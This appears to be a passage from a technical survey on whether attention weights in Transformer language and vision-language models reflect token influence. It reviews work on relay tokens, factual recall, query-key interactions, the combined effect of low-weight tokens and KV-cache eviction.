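If positions fill up with content from other tokens, the token labels on an attention plot may no longer be meaningful in the upper layers. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this on BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, using 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens. They trained a linear map to recover a position's input vector from its vector in a given layer, then checked whether the result was closer to the correct token than to any other token in the same text. In the last layer, this was true for 93% of tokens. Even without a trained map, the vectors stayed close to their original tokens up to about layer 4.

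They also measured how much of each vector depended on its own token. For every input token they computed the gradient of the position's vector, took its length, and divided by the total for all tokens:

| After layer | Own token's share (median) | Positions where another token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The first share, 10.7%, looks much lower than the 81% that Kobayashi and colleagues found for a position's own vector in one attention block of BERT. Part of the difference arises because they add up all the context vectors before taking the length, so opposing contributions cancel, whereas Brunner and colleagues add up a separate length for each token. In a text of 58 tokens, an even split would give each token 1.7%, so 10.7% is still about six times the average share.

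The two results are compatible if a token's identity takes up only a small part of its vector, since picking the right token out of 58 candidates takes little information. In a deep layer, the vector at "parties" usually still allows "parties" to be recovered, but most of what determines that vector, and therefore what a weight on it applies to, may come from other words.

In newer text generators, even a token's identity can disappear from the vector at its position. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on vectors from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to name the token at a position or one of its neighbours. This worked well for most tokens, but at the last token of a name or of a word split into several pieces, accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers, both for that token and for the ones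 before it. In "Star Wars", for example, the classifiers soon fail to identify "Wars" from the vector at its own position. Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model replaces the separate pieces with one representation of the whole name. A linear classifier can miss information that the model stores in another form, so "erasure" may be too strong a word. Still, token labels seem least reliable at the positions where a model assembles a name, and these positions matter a great deal for recalling facts.

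### Facts gathered at the end of a name

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the subject is "Beats Music" and the correct answer is "Apple". For each of two models, GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. To find the layers in which information about the subject reaches the last position, they blocked that position from attending to the subject in a band of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). Blocking this attention in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

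The subject's vectors change a great deal before the last position attends to them. Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the last subject token into a ranking of vocabulary items and looked at the top 50. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". The share of these items that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the share at the first subject token or at the position after the name. The last subject token is the only one in the name that can attend to all the others.

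Most of the added material, however, came from feed-forward sublayers rather than from other tokens. Switching off ten early feed-forward sublayers at this position lowered the share by about 88%, while switching off attention sublayers lowered it by less than 30%. Attention brings the pieces of the name together, and the feed-forward sublayers then add what the model learned about that name in training. Rollout has no term for what the feed-forward sublayers add.

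For the final step, they checked whether any attention sublayer's output at the last position had the eventual answer as its top-ranked token. Under normal conditions this happened for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL. They then blocked the last position's attention to various tokens:

| Blocked for the last position | Prompts where attention delivers the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2% |
| Last subject token | 37.7% |
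| All subject tokens | 30.2% |
| Everything except the last subject token | 23.5% |

Blocking only the last token of the name caused most of the damage caused by blocking the whole name. The earlier tokens mattered largely because the last one had already collected their information, so low weights on them would be a poor measure of their importance. The bottom row suggests that the name's last token is not the only relay, because the prompt's last position also needs information about what is being asked about the subject.

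Geva and colleagues point out that blocking attention in some layers does not remove information that earlier layers have already passed on, so the measured effects may be underestimates. The experiments trace the routes information takes, but they do not compare each token's influence with its attention weight. They show that a name's early tokens can matter without a direct connection to the output, but not how often an attention plot would show low weights for those tokens.

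*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) followed up on this work in 17 models and found the same collection point, the last subject token, in most of them. The study added noise to the subject's input vectors, restored one sublayer's output at a time, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. In the GPT and Llama families, restoring the early feed-forward sublayers at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention sublayers at that token also had large effects, which suggests that recall in these models depends more on moving information between positions.

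The size of that difference is uncertain because the tests disagreed. When Choe and colleagues cut out only the most important attention sublayer in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the restored effect shrank by 8%, compared with 84% for the feed-forward sublayer. They attribute the small drop to information taking other paths around the blocked attention sublayer. Switching off five attention sublayers in a row, however, caused a large drop in related vocabulary. There were also exceptions within model families. Llama-3.2-3B behaved more like Qwen on this last test, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

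### Label words that stand in for whole examples

Prompts that contain worked examples are a clear case of influence without direct attention. A user may show a model a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review to classify. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that label words like "Positive" collect information from the example text in early layers, and that the final position draws that information from the label words in later layers. They tested this on GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four classification tasks.

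Blocking the label words from attending to the preceding text in the first five layers markedly changed the models' outputs. Blocking them in the last five layers made almost no difference, and neither did blocking randomly chosen other words. These results fit the proposed order, in which the label words have already collected information from the preceding text by the last layers.

Wang and colleagues then ran the examples through the model once, stored the vectors of the label words and of formatting such as "Sentiment:", and discarded the rest. The new review could attend only to the stored vectors, so its attention weights on the words of the example texts were all exactly 0.

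| What the model keeps of the examples | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT-J accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.90% | 56.82% |
| Stored vectors of label words and formatting | 45.04% | 55.59% |
| The same words, processed without the example texts | 38.77% | 40.83% |
| Stored vectors of formatting and random other words | 39.96% | 31.51% |
| The best of 20 such random sets | 41.72% | 52.34% |

GPT-J lost about one percentage point. It lost 16 when the same words were processed without the example texts. The difference of almost 15 points is the effect of text that received no direct attention from the new review.

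The last row shows that words other than the label words can also carry information to the output. One lucky choice of other words did nearly as well in GPT-J, though it matched the full model's individual answers less often (71% of the time, against 89% for the label words).

High attention weights were informative in deep layers, where the final position's attention to the label words predicted the model's answer well, with a score approaching 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But these weights did not show which words in the examples had shaped the label's vector.

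### Sentiment stored at punctuation

Separators and punctuation can hold information, although earlier sections described them mostly as places where attention has little effect. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then asked how one of the two feels about an invitation. The attention heads that retrieved the person's preference attended mainly to the comma after the phrase stating it, and less to the words in the phrase.

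Researchers tested whether the commas after phrases such as "hates parties" carried the phrases' sentiment. They swapped in value vectors from a story with the opposite preferences and froze all attention weights, so any change had to come from the vectors' content. They then measured the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". Swapping the phrases without their commas shrank the gap by 38%, swapping only the commas shrank it by 37%, and swapping both shrank it by 75%. About half of the combined effect therefore came through the commas.

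Tigges and colleagues put irrelevant text after each preference in a story and compared the effect of swapping the period with the effect of swapping the phrase before it. The ratio of the period's effect to the phrase's effect rose from 0.29 with no extra text to 0.63 after 10 tokens, 0.92 after 18 and 1.15 after 22. Low attention weights on the original words may therefore be an especially poor guide to whether those words matter in long texts, though this result comes from one model and one kind of story.

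Tigges and colleagues found similar results with real film reviews. They selected reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, then removed the component of the model's vectors that encodes sentiment. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas caused nearly half of that drop, lowering accuracy to 82%, although many of those commas did not end a phrase that expressed an opinion.

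Other models rely much less on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer logic questions, then set the vectors at some positions to zero, one layer at a time. They tested whether periods and question marks were necessary (accuracy collapses without them) and sufficient (accuracy survives with nothing else). Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

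The GPT-2 result may overstate the case, because the question mark is the last token of the prompt. If the model reads its answer from that position, as classifiers of this type usually do, the late layers would be expected to depend on little else. The periods provide better evidence. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first period with one from a different prompt and counted how often the model then answered according to that other prompt. In DeepSeek, the rate rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then immediately fell back. Replacing the sentence itself lost much of its effect at the same layer. Information from the sentence seems to have moved to the period there, but stayed only briefly. In Gemma, replacing the period had a negligible effect at every layer.

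### Whether deep layers need context in their values

All these relays need a value vector that contains more than its own token. In the two-layer example, B can pass A on only because its value in layer 2 includes what it collected in layer 1. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, asked what happens if a model has no such values in its deep layers. They trained models in which the values in the last third of the layers depend only on which token stands at a position, while queries and keys still depend on the context. For a model with 12 layers and 135 million parameters, the prediction error on new text (lower is better) was as follows:

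| Value vectors | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Standard in all layers | 0.854 |
| Context-free in the last four layers | 0.845 |
| Context-free plus standard in the last four layers | 0.845 |
| Context-free in all 12 layers | 0.872 |

Removing context from the value vectors in the deep layers slightly improved the model, and adding it back brought no further gain. Removing it from every layer made the model worse, so the early and middle layers need values that carry information collected from other tokens.

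He and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 780 million parameters. Their preferred version looks up each token's value in a large learned table, and it raised the average score over 21 tests from 0.260 to 0.272 for the same amount of computation. Some of that gain may come from the extra parameters in the table. A version that computes context-free values without a table scored 0.259, about the same as the standard model. These results suggest that a model of this size can do without context in the values of its deep layers, but they don't establish that removing it improves the model.

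In a model built this way, an attention weight in the last third of the layers applies to the content of the token it is labeled with. Even if that weight is low, the predicting position may have received the token's content through another token in the first two thirds of the layers. The token can also affect the queries and keys that determine the weights in the last third.

He and colleagues trained their models from scratch with this design, so the result doesn't show that deep values in existing models lack context. When Geva and colleagues fed the subject's early-layer vectors to later attention sublayers of GPT-2 XL in place of the current ones, attention delivered the right answer up to 50% less often. That test changed the keys as well as the values, but it suggests that a standard model comes to rely on the context its positions have collected, even if another model could learn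 to work without it.

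## How an input changes where the model attends

In the routes described so far, a token affects the output by supplying content that attention or the residual connection carries forward. A token can also affect which other tokens a head attends to, and its own content then doesn't have to enter the weighted sum. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) trains a toy head in which these two roles are separate. The head receives a list of items and an extra token that supplies only the query. It must use queries and keys to find the right item, and values to read that item's content. The extra token is not on the list, so it receives no attention weight, but it determines which item the head reads.

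### A change in one token's score

Within one layer, each key depends only on the vector at its own position, a fact *Sessa* (2026) uses in a proof. Changing the vector at an earlier position $j$ therefore changes only $j$'s score at position $i$. The other weights change too, but only because all the weights must sum to 1.

Write $a_j$ for token $j$'s weight, $s_j$ for its score, $v_j$ for its projected value and $y$ for the head's output. The derivatives of softmax are

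$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = -a_j a_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

Multiplying each by the matching value and adding up gives the effect on the output:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = a_j v_j - a_j\sum_k a_k v_k = a_j\,(v_j - y)$$

When a token's score rises slightly, the output moves towards that token's value, $v_j$, in proportion to the token's current weight, so a low weight does mean a small effect for small changes. For example, at a weight of 0.01, raising the score by 0.1 moves the output about a thousandth of the distance to $v_j$.

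As with deletion, the effect can be zero even when the weight is high, if the value $v_j$ equals the output $y$. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example of three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two scores leaves the output at 1, because the weight moves to the other token with the same value. Suppressing both changes the output to 0.

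Replacing one word with another can change a score by several points, and the derivative is then a poor guide. If the score rises by $\delta$, the new weight and the new output are exactly

$$a_j' = \frac{a_j e^{\delta}}{1 - a_j + a_j e^{\delta}}, \qquad y' - y = \frac{a_j' - a_j}{1 - a_j}\,(v_j - y)$$

For a token that starts with a weight of 0.01, this gives the following results, with each movement expressed as a share of the distance from $y$ to $v_j$:

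| Rise in score | New weight | Movement predicted by the derivative | Actual movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.169 | 3% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.600 | 5% | 60% |
| 7 | 0.917 | 7% | 92% |

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a token's attention weight follows an S-shaped curve when only that token's key varies. A weight of 0.01 is on the flat lower end of the curve, just before the steep part.

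As the score is lowered without limit, the weight approaches 0 and the formula becomes the one for removal with renormalisation. A low weight therefore limits how much deleting a token can change the head's output, but not how much replacing it can. Suppose a head that attends to names gives "store" a weight of 0.01. If "Susan" replaced "store", the weight might be 0.6. The low weight describes how this word matches this query, and another word in the same position could produce quite a different output.

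A token's low weight is a fair guide to the effect of replacing it if no plausible substitute would score much higher. For example, if a token has a weight of 0.001 and its substitutes score at most 2 points higher, the weight stays below 0.0075 after any of these replacements.

### A change in the query

A change to the query affects every score at once. If the query changes by $\Delta q$, each score changes by $\Delta q \cdot k_k/\sqrt{d}$, and for a small change the output moves by

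$$\Delta y \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_k a_k\,(\Delta q\cdot k_k)\,(v_k - y)$$

*Echo* (2026) derives the exact derivative behind this formula. Each term contains the weight of the token the head reads from. The weight of the token that changed the query has no special role, so it does not scale the result.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Tokens A, B and T have projected values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Something about T changes the query so that A and B exchange scores, while T's own score and all the values stay the same:

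| Token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.976 | 1 | 0.018 |
| B | 1 | 0.018 | 5 | 0.976 |
| T | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 |

The head's output moves from (0.98, 0.02) to (0.02, 0.98), a distance of 1.35. Zeroing T's value in this head would move the output by less than 0.01.

T can reach the query in two ways. If T is the token at the position that attends, the residual connection carries it there without any attention weight. If T is elsewhere, a head in an earlier layer must first copy some of its content to that position. This second route requires some weight on T in an earlier layer, so near-zero weights on T in every earlier layer would be evidence against it. But even a small addition to the query can shift attention between two positions if it lines up with the difference between their keys.

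Softmax gives the same weights when every score rises by the same amount, so only differences between scores matter. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) therefore measure how strongly an earlier component affects a head's attention by the spread of its effects across the tokens, not by their average. In Pythia-6.9B, they removed one component at a time from what the attention sublayers receive. Within a layer, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the resulting damage to the model's predictions.

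### The repeated name in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 points.

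Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 attention heads. At the second "John", some of these heads attend to the first "John" or the word after it, and record that the name has already occurred and where. At the final "to", four S-Inhibition heads collect this information, giving the second "John" an average weight of 0.51. They write it into the vector at "to", from which later heads compute their queries. Three of these later heads, the Name Movers, give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name to the output.

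The Name Movers put a high weight on "Mary" and low weights on both occurrences of "John". The low weight on "John" does not show that the name is irrelevant, because it is itself an effect of the name being repeated. To test what the low weights depend on, Wang and colleagues also ran the model on sentences with three unrelated names. They inserted the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run, but only where those outputs feed into the Name Movers' queries. The gap between the two names' scores fell, and the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

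A second experiment separated two kinds of information in the S-Inhibition heads' output: which name is repeated, and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues left the sentence as it was and replaced the output of these heads with output from altered sentences. The table gives the score of the right name minus that of the repeated name:

| Identity of the repeated name | Position correct | Position inverted |
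|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

"Inverted" information pointed to "Mary" instead of "John". When both the position and the word information were inverted, the Name Movers attended to "John" and copied it, and the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Position had the larger effect, so much of the information that reaches the queries identifies a place in the sentence, and the word itself matters less.

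The first "John" is the best example of this route. The S-Inhibition heads do not attend to it directly and the Name Movers mostly give it little weight, but its position largely determines which name the model produces. Judging the second "John" by the Name Movers alone is also misleading, but it is a weaker example because a plot of the S-Inhibition heads would show its weight of 0.51.

Changing the text had effects that fit this account. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeated the right answer so that both names occurred twice. The gap shrank from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. Repeating "John" once more in the same place slightly widened the gap, to 3.64. Wang and colleagues caution that they do not fully understand what the heads do in these longer texts.

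The 26 heads are also only part of the explanation. On their own they reproduce 87% of the gap, and when the experimenters switched off all the Name Movers, other heads took over and the gap fell by only 5%. The experimenters also searched for combinations of heads to remove and found cases where the 26 heads and the full model differed by up to 3.09 points. These results don't establish what else the model uses, but the replacement experiments still show that the S-Inhibition heads control where the Name Movers attend.

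### Tracing a score to features of the query and key

Later work asks which properties of the two tokens produce a score. Researchers split each position's vector into features, directions that correspond to recognisable properties such as "first name". If the vector at $i$ is a sum of parts $u_m$ and the vector at $j$ a sum of parts $w_n$, the score is a sum over all pairs (leaving out offsets and normalisation):

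$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_m\sum_n (u_m W^Q)\cdot(w_n W^K)$$

With 10 features on each side there are 100 terms, but a few can account for most of the score. In an example in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), one pair of features interacts much more strongly than any other. The same paper separates a head's behavior for an average query from what depends on the particular query. This distinguishes tokens the head always attends to from tokens it attends to only in the right context. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares matching directions in the query and key to a key and a lock, which together let a value pass.

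Anthropic's researchers studied this problem because their earlier method, *Circuit Tracing*, did not explain attention. It graphs how features inside a model affect one another, but treats the attention weights as constants. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph linked the first "Sally" directly to the answer, without showing why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

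Kamath and colleagues split the attention scores into pairs of features and found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and especially to names of aunts and uncles. They then suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in about 3–10% of the heads, but only in the calculation of the scores. The values in those heads still carried "Sally", but the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead.

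An input can influence the answer through the query, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to whether a banana is yellow and "No" to whether it is red. In both cases, information flows from "banana" to the position of the colour word, and the features at "banana" do not differ in a way that would explain the two answers. However, different attention heads carry the information, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not. The colour word supplies the query, so it determines which group attends to "banana" without having to be part of the information those heads collect there.

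Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one on the query side of these heads. The first group attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped distinguish a correct sum, 18 + 5 = 23, from an incorrect one. The researchers chose these individual prompts, so the results show that the route exists in a commercial language model but not how common it is.

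An attention weight depends on the scores of competing tokens as well as the token's own score, so explaining that one score does not fully explain the weight. Kamath and colleagues had to look for this competition by hand, whereas Franco, Rohr and colleagues include it in the calculation in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). They remove pieces of information from the query or the keys, recompute the softmax each time, and stop when the chosen weight falls below a threshold. Their results suggest that a vector can change very little and still lead to different attention. In sentences with a repeated name, removing the pieces they identified often changed GPT-2's performance measurably, although the altered vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals.

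Franco and colleagues also found that GPT-2 uses different information depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. One of the S-Inhibition heads writes the same feature into the final "to", which makes the query match "Kelly". Raising Kelly's score lowers Jack's weight even if Jack's score stays the same. When the correct name comes first, the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The evidence for these feature labels is weaker than the evidence from the interventions, because a language model both wrote and judged the descriptions, and the share that passed a statistical test was 63% in GPT-2 small but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

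### What fixed weights leave out

Suppose that a change in the input turns the weights $a_k$ into $a_k'$ and the projected values $v_k$ into $v_k'$. The change in a head's output splits exactly into two sums:

$$y' - y = \sum_k a_k\,(v_k' - v_k) + \sum_k (a_k' - a_k)\,v_k'$$

Any score that combines values with fixed weights measures only the first sum. This is true of norm-based analysis, contribution weights and, by design, value zeroing. In the example with A, B and T, no value changes, so the first sum is 0 and the second accounts for the whole movement of 1.35. Correcting for the length and direction of the value vectors cannot recover that movement. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the features with the most effect through a head's values are not necessarily the ones that set its attention scores.

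Ordinary gradients include both sums, but they describe only the effects of very small changes. When one token has nearly all the weight, small changes in the query hardly affect the output, so the gradient can be small even if replacing the query would shift the head's attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues found many such errors among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. They largely corrected them by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

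Chen and colleagues keep the weights fixed but still trace where the scores came from. They divide the credit for each attended token equally among its query, key and value, and follow each share back to earlier components. In GPT-2 small, S-Inhibition heads typically ranked first among the inputs to the Name Movers' queries but only around tenth among the inputs to their keys, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found by intervention. The equal division is a convention, so the numbers do not measure how much the output would change if a component were altered. Some components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the sentence repeated a name.

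## What many low-weight tokens do together

If a thousand tokens each have an attention weight of 0.0005, together they account for half of a head's attention. Each one looks negligible on a plot, and removing it moves the head's output by at most about a thousandth of the length of the longest value vector. Removing all thousand can move the output by as much as that whole length.

In a long text, nearly all the attention weights have to be tiny. If attention were spread evenly over 128,000 tokens, each token would have a weight of about eight millionths. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DropKV, measured the tokens with the lowest attention in three language models at this length and found that the largest weight among them was typically three or four millionths. A hundred thousand tokens with a weight of three millionths each would together hold 30% of the total attention.

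### Removing a group

Let $J$ be a group of tokens, $P$ the sum of their weights and $a$ the head's output. As with a single token, deleting the group multiplies the remaining weights by $1/(1-P)$. This gives the group removal formula, which Zhang and colleagues prove:

$$\Delta = \frac{a - \sum_{i\in J} p_i v_i}{1-P} - a = \frac{\sum_{i\in J} p_i\,(a - v_i)}{1-P}$$

If the group has only one member, this is the single-token formula. Another form is easier to interpret. Write $m$ for the average value in the group and $r$ for the average value of the remaining tokens, each with weights rescaled to sum to 1. Then $a = Pm + (1-P)r$, and

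$$\Delta = P\,(r - m)$$

A group therefore has a large effect if it holds much of the weight and its average value differs from that of the other tokens. In the following invented cases, the remaining tokens have an average value of (1, 0), and a group of 1,000 tokens holds half the weight:

| Values in the group | Head's output | Change under value zeroing | Change under removal with renormalisation |
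|---|---|---|---|
| All (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Half (0, 1), half (0, −1) | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Half (1, 1), half (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |

When all the values are (0, 1), the terms $p_i(a - v_i)$ point the same way and add up. Removing one token moves the output by only 0.00035, but removing all 1,000 moves it about 2,000 times as far. The sum of the terms is 1,000 times as large as a single term, and dividing by $1-P$ doubles it.

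When the values are (1, 1) and (1, −1), removing one token moves the output by 0.0005, but removing the whole group changes nothing because the terms cancel in pairs. With (0, 1) and (0, −1), the contributions themselves cancel, so zeroing the whole group's values has no effect. Removing the group still doubles the output, because the other tokens then receive the half of the weight that the group held.

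Testing tokens one at a time therefore can't establish what a group does, unless every single effect is exactly zero. Cancellation also makes it hard to choose which tokens to delete. If all weights are equal and each value is a single number, finding half of the tokens whose removal leaves the output unchanged means splitting a list of numbers into two groups of equal size and sum. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that finding the least harmful group to delete is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

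### Whether small effects add up in real models

The terms cannot cancel completely if the differences $a - v_i$ all point at least slightly in some common direction. For each sampled pair of a head and a position, Zhang and colleagues looked for the direction that best fits the differences and recorded $c$, the smallest cosine between that direction and any of the differences. If $c$ is positive, the sum of the terms is at least $c$ times as long as it would be if they all pointed the same way. $c$ was positive for 91% of the sampled pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and for 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

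The guarantee is weak, however, because the median $c$ was only 0.07 to 0.11, so about nine tenths of the total could still cancel. The condition held in about 16% of cases in the first layer of Llama, and in fewer than 10% in the first four layers of Qwen.

Single effects were nevertheless a good guide to which tokens to delete. On shorter texts, Zhang and colleagues compared small groups of tokens by brute force. Deleting the tokens with the smallest single effects typically changed the output at most 1.16 times as much as deleting the group of the same size that changed it least. But deleting most of the low-weight tokens can still change the output a lot, even when they are chosen well.

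Many low-weight tokens can together have a much larger effect than expected from their total weight. In *MOMENTKV*, Li, Li and Lan (2026) let Llama-3-8B keep only 128 of 4,096 tokens, chosen by the attention each had accumulated. The discarded tokens had held less than 8% of the attention weight on average, but removing them changed the attention output by more than 20% of its length on average, with peaks above 60% in the earliest layers. The average value vector of the discarded tokens was nearly at right angles to that of the kept tokens, so giving the kept tokens more weight could not make up for the loss.

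If the averages of the kept and discarded tokens' value vectors were at right angles and had the same length, and the discarded tokens held 8% of the weight, the error would be about 12%, not 20%. Some layers lost far more weight than the average, which could explain part of the difference. Attention sinks may also contribute, because a kept token with a high weight and a short value vector shortens the average of the kept tokens.

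Li and colleagues then replaced the discarded tokens with a compact summary of how many there were, their mean key and value, and how their values varied with their keys. The model uses this summary to estimate what the discarded tokens would have contributed for each new query. On two collections of long-text tests, this method did better at every cache size than methods that only discard tokens. This suggests that the discarded tokens together held useful information, although the method also differed in which tokens it discarded.

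### Weakly attended image patches and invented objects

*Focus Matters* tests how low-weight tokens jointly affect what a model writes. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder processes the image and passes the result to a language model. The encoder is a Transformer whose tokens are image patches. In the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention is spread widely in the early layers, concentrates on a few patches in layers 11 to 17 (of 24), and then spreads out again.

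The measurements concern the quarter of the image tokens that receive the least attention in a layer. Call this group $J$, and let $\alpha$ be its share of the attention weight, averaged over heads and positions. The paper compares the length of the group's joint contribution with the length of the whole output, then divides by $\alpha$ to get the influence per unit of attention, $G$:

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_h \|A_J^h V_J^h\|}{\sum_h \|A^h V^h\|}, \qquad G = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}$$

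Here $A^h V^h$ contains the outputs of head $h$ at all positions, before the output matrix is applied, and $A_J^h V_J^h$ contains the part that comes from the group. If the group has 2% of the weight and its contribution is 6% as long as the output, $G$ is 3. The measure adds the group's vectors before taking the length, so it accounts for cancellation within the group.

In the middle layers of LLaVA, the group's share of the weight fell sharply while its contribution remained noticeable, so $G$ rose. Qwen-2.5-VL and Shikra-7B showed the same pattern to different degrees. *Focus Matters* concludes that these tokens are influential relative to their weight but do not dominate the output. $G$ can be high even if the group's value vectors are not unusually long, because the whole output vector may be short.

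To test the effect on the text, the experimenters asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 500 photographs in detail and counted the objects it invented. In layers 11 to 17, they replaced the values of a quarter of the image tokens with the image's mean value:

| Tokens that received the mean value | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented share of all objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 13.3% |
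| Least-attended quarter | 30.8% | 9.6% |
| Random quarter | 39.6% | 12.6% |
| Most-attended quarter | 42.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing the values of the least-attended quarter of tokens with zeros or with values from another image, instead of the mean, gave similar results (33.4% and 31.4%), so the reduction came from losing the original values and not from a particular replacement. In the early and late layers, choosing the least-attended tokens had no significant advantage over choosing random ones.

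The replacement hardly affected how well the descriptions matched the objects in the pictures. A combined score for correct and complete mentions went from 74.2 to 74.1. Someone who wants only the correct objects could ignore these tokens, but they are needed to explain why the model mentioned a chair that isn't there. Replacing 40% of the tokens lowered the score to 69.1, so some weakly attended patches evidently contained useful content.

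The experimenters also recalculated the probability of each object's name in the original descriptions. Replacing the values with the mean lowered the probability of invented objects by about 14% on average and that of real ones by about 2%. It also raised the share of attention that the language model gave to the image from 8.9% to 14.7%. Some of the effect may therefore have come from this shift in attention, as well as from the content the encoder passed on.

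Strengthening the same tokens had the opposite effect. Multiplying the tokens' joint contribution by five, with the attention weights unchanged, raised the share of descriptions with an invented object from 45.0% to 57.6%. At that strength the descriptions were poor in every respect, and the combined score fell to 34.7. Doubling the contribution, which is closer to normal operation, raised the share only to 48.4%. That share was 12.6 percentage points higher than after an equally large change to the most-attended tokens, and 5.7 points higher than after one to random tokens.

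The effect was much smaller in newer models. Replacing the values of the least-attended quarter lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 31.4% to 29.8% in Qwen-2.5-VL and from 28.6% to 27.8% in InternVL-2.5, or by eight and four descriptions out of 500, respectively. In the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the share fell from 41.0% to 32.2%. The LLaVA results are good evidence that weakly attended tokens can jointly change a model's answers, but they do not measure how much such tokens matter in other models.

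### Deleting most of a model's cache

Engineers test small weights on a larger scale when they try to save memory. Each new token a language model generates attends to all the earlier ones, so the system stores their keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with the text. For Phi-3-mini, a small model, 128,000 tokens take up about 48 GB, compared with about 7 GB for the model itself.

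Many systems therefore evict tokens, permanently deleting the keys and values they predict the model will not need. Eviction removes a very large group of tokens, often 90% or 95% of the text, and renormalises the attention weights of the rest. The model's accuracy afterwards shows how much it depended on that group.

SnapKV ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the last few positions of the prompt. It also raises the scores of tokens next to a strongly attended one, so it can keep a token whose own weight is low. Later methods also use the tokens' values. These include the 2024 value-norm method, CriticalKV and AnDPro (both 2025), and DropKV (October 2026), which scores each token by the effect of removing only that token. CriticalKV uses the length of the projected value but fills half of the available space by weight alone. AnDPro multiplies the weight by how far the value extends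 in the direction of the head's output, much like a contribution weight.

When a token's value equals the head's output, AnDPro tends to keep the token because it contributes a lot, but DropKV deletes it because the other tokens average to the same vector.

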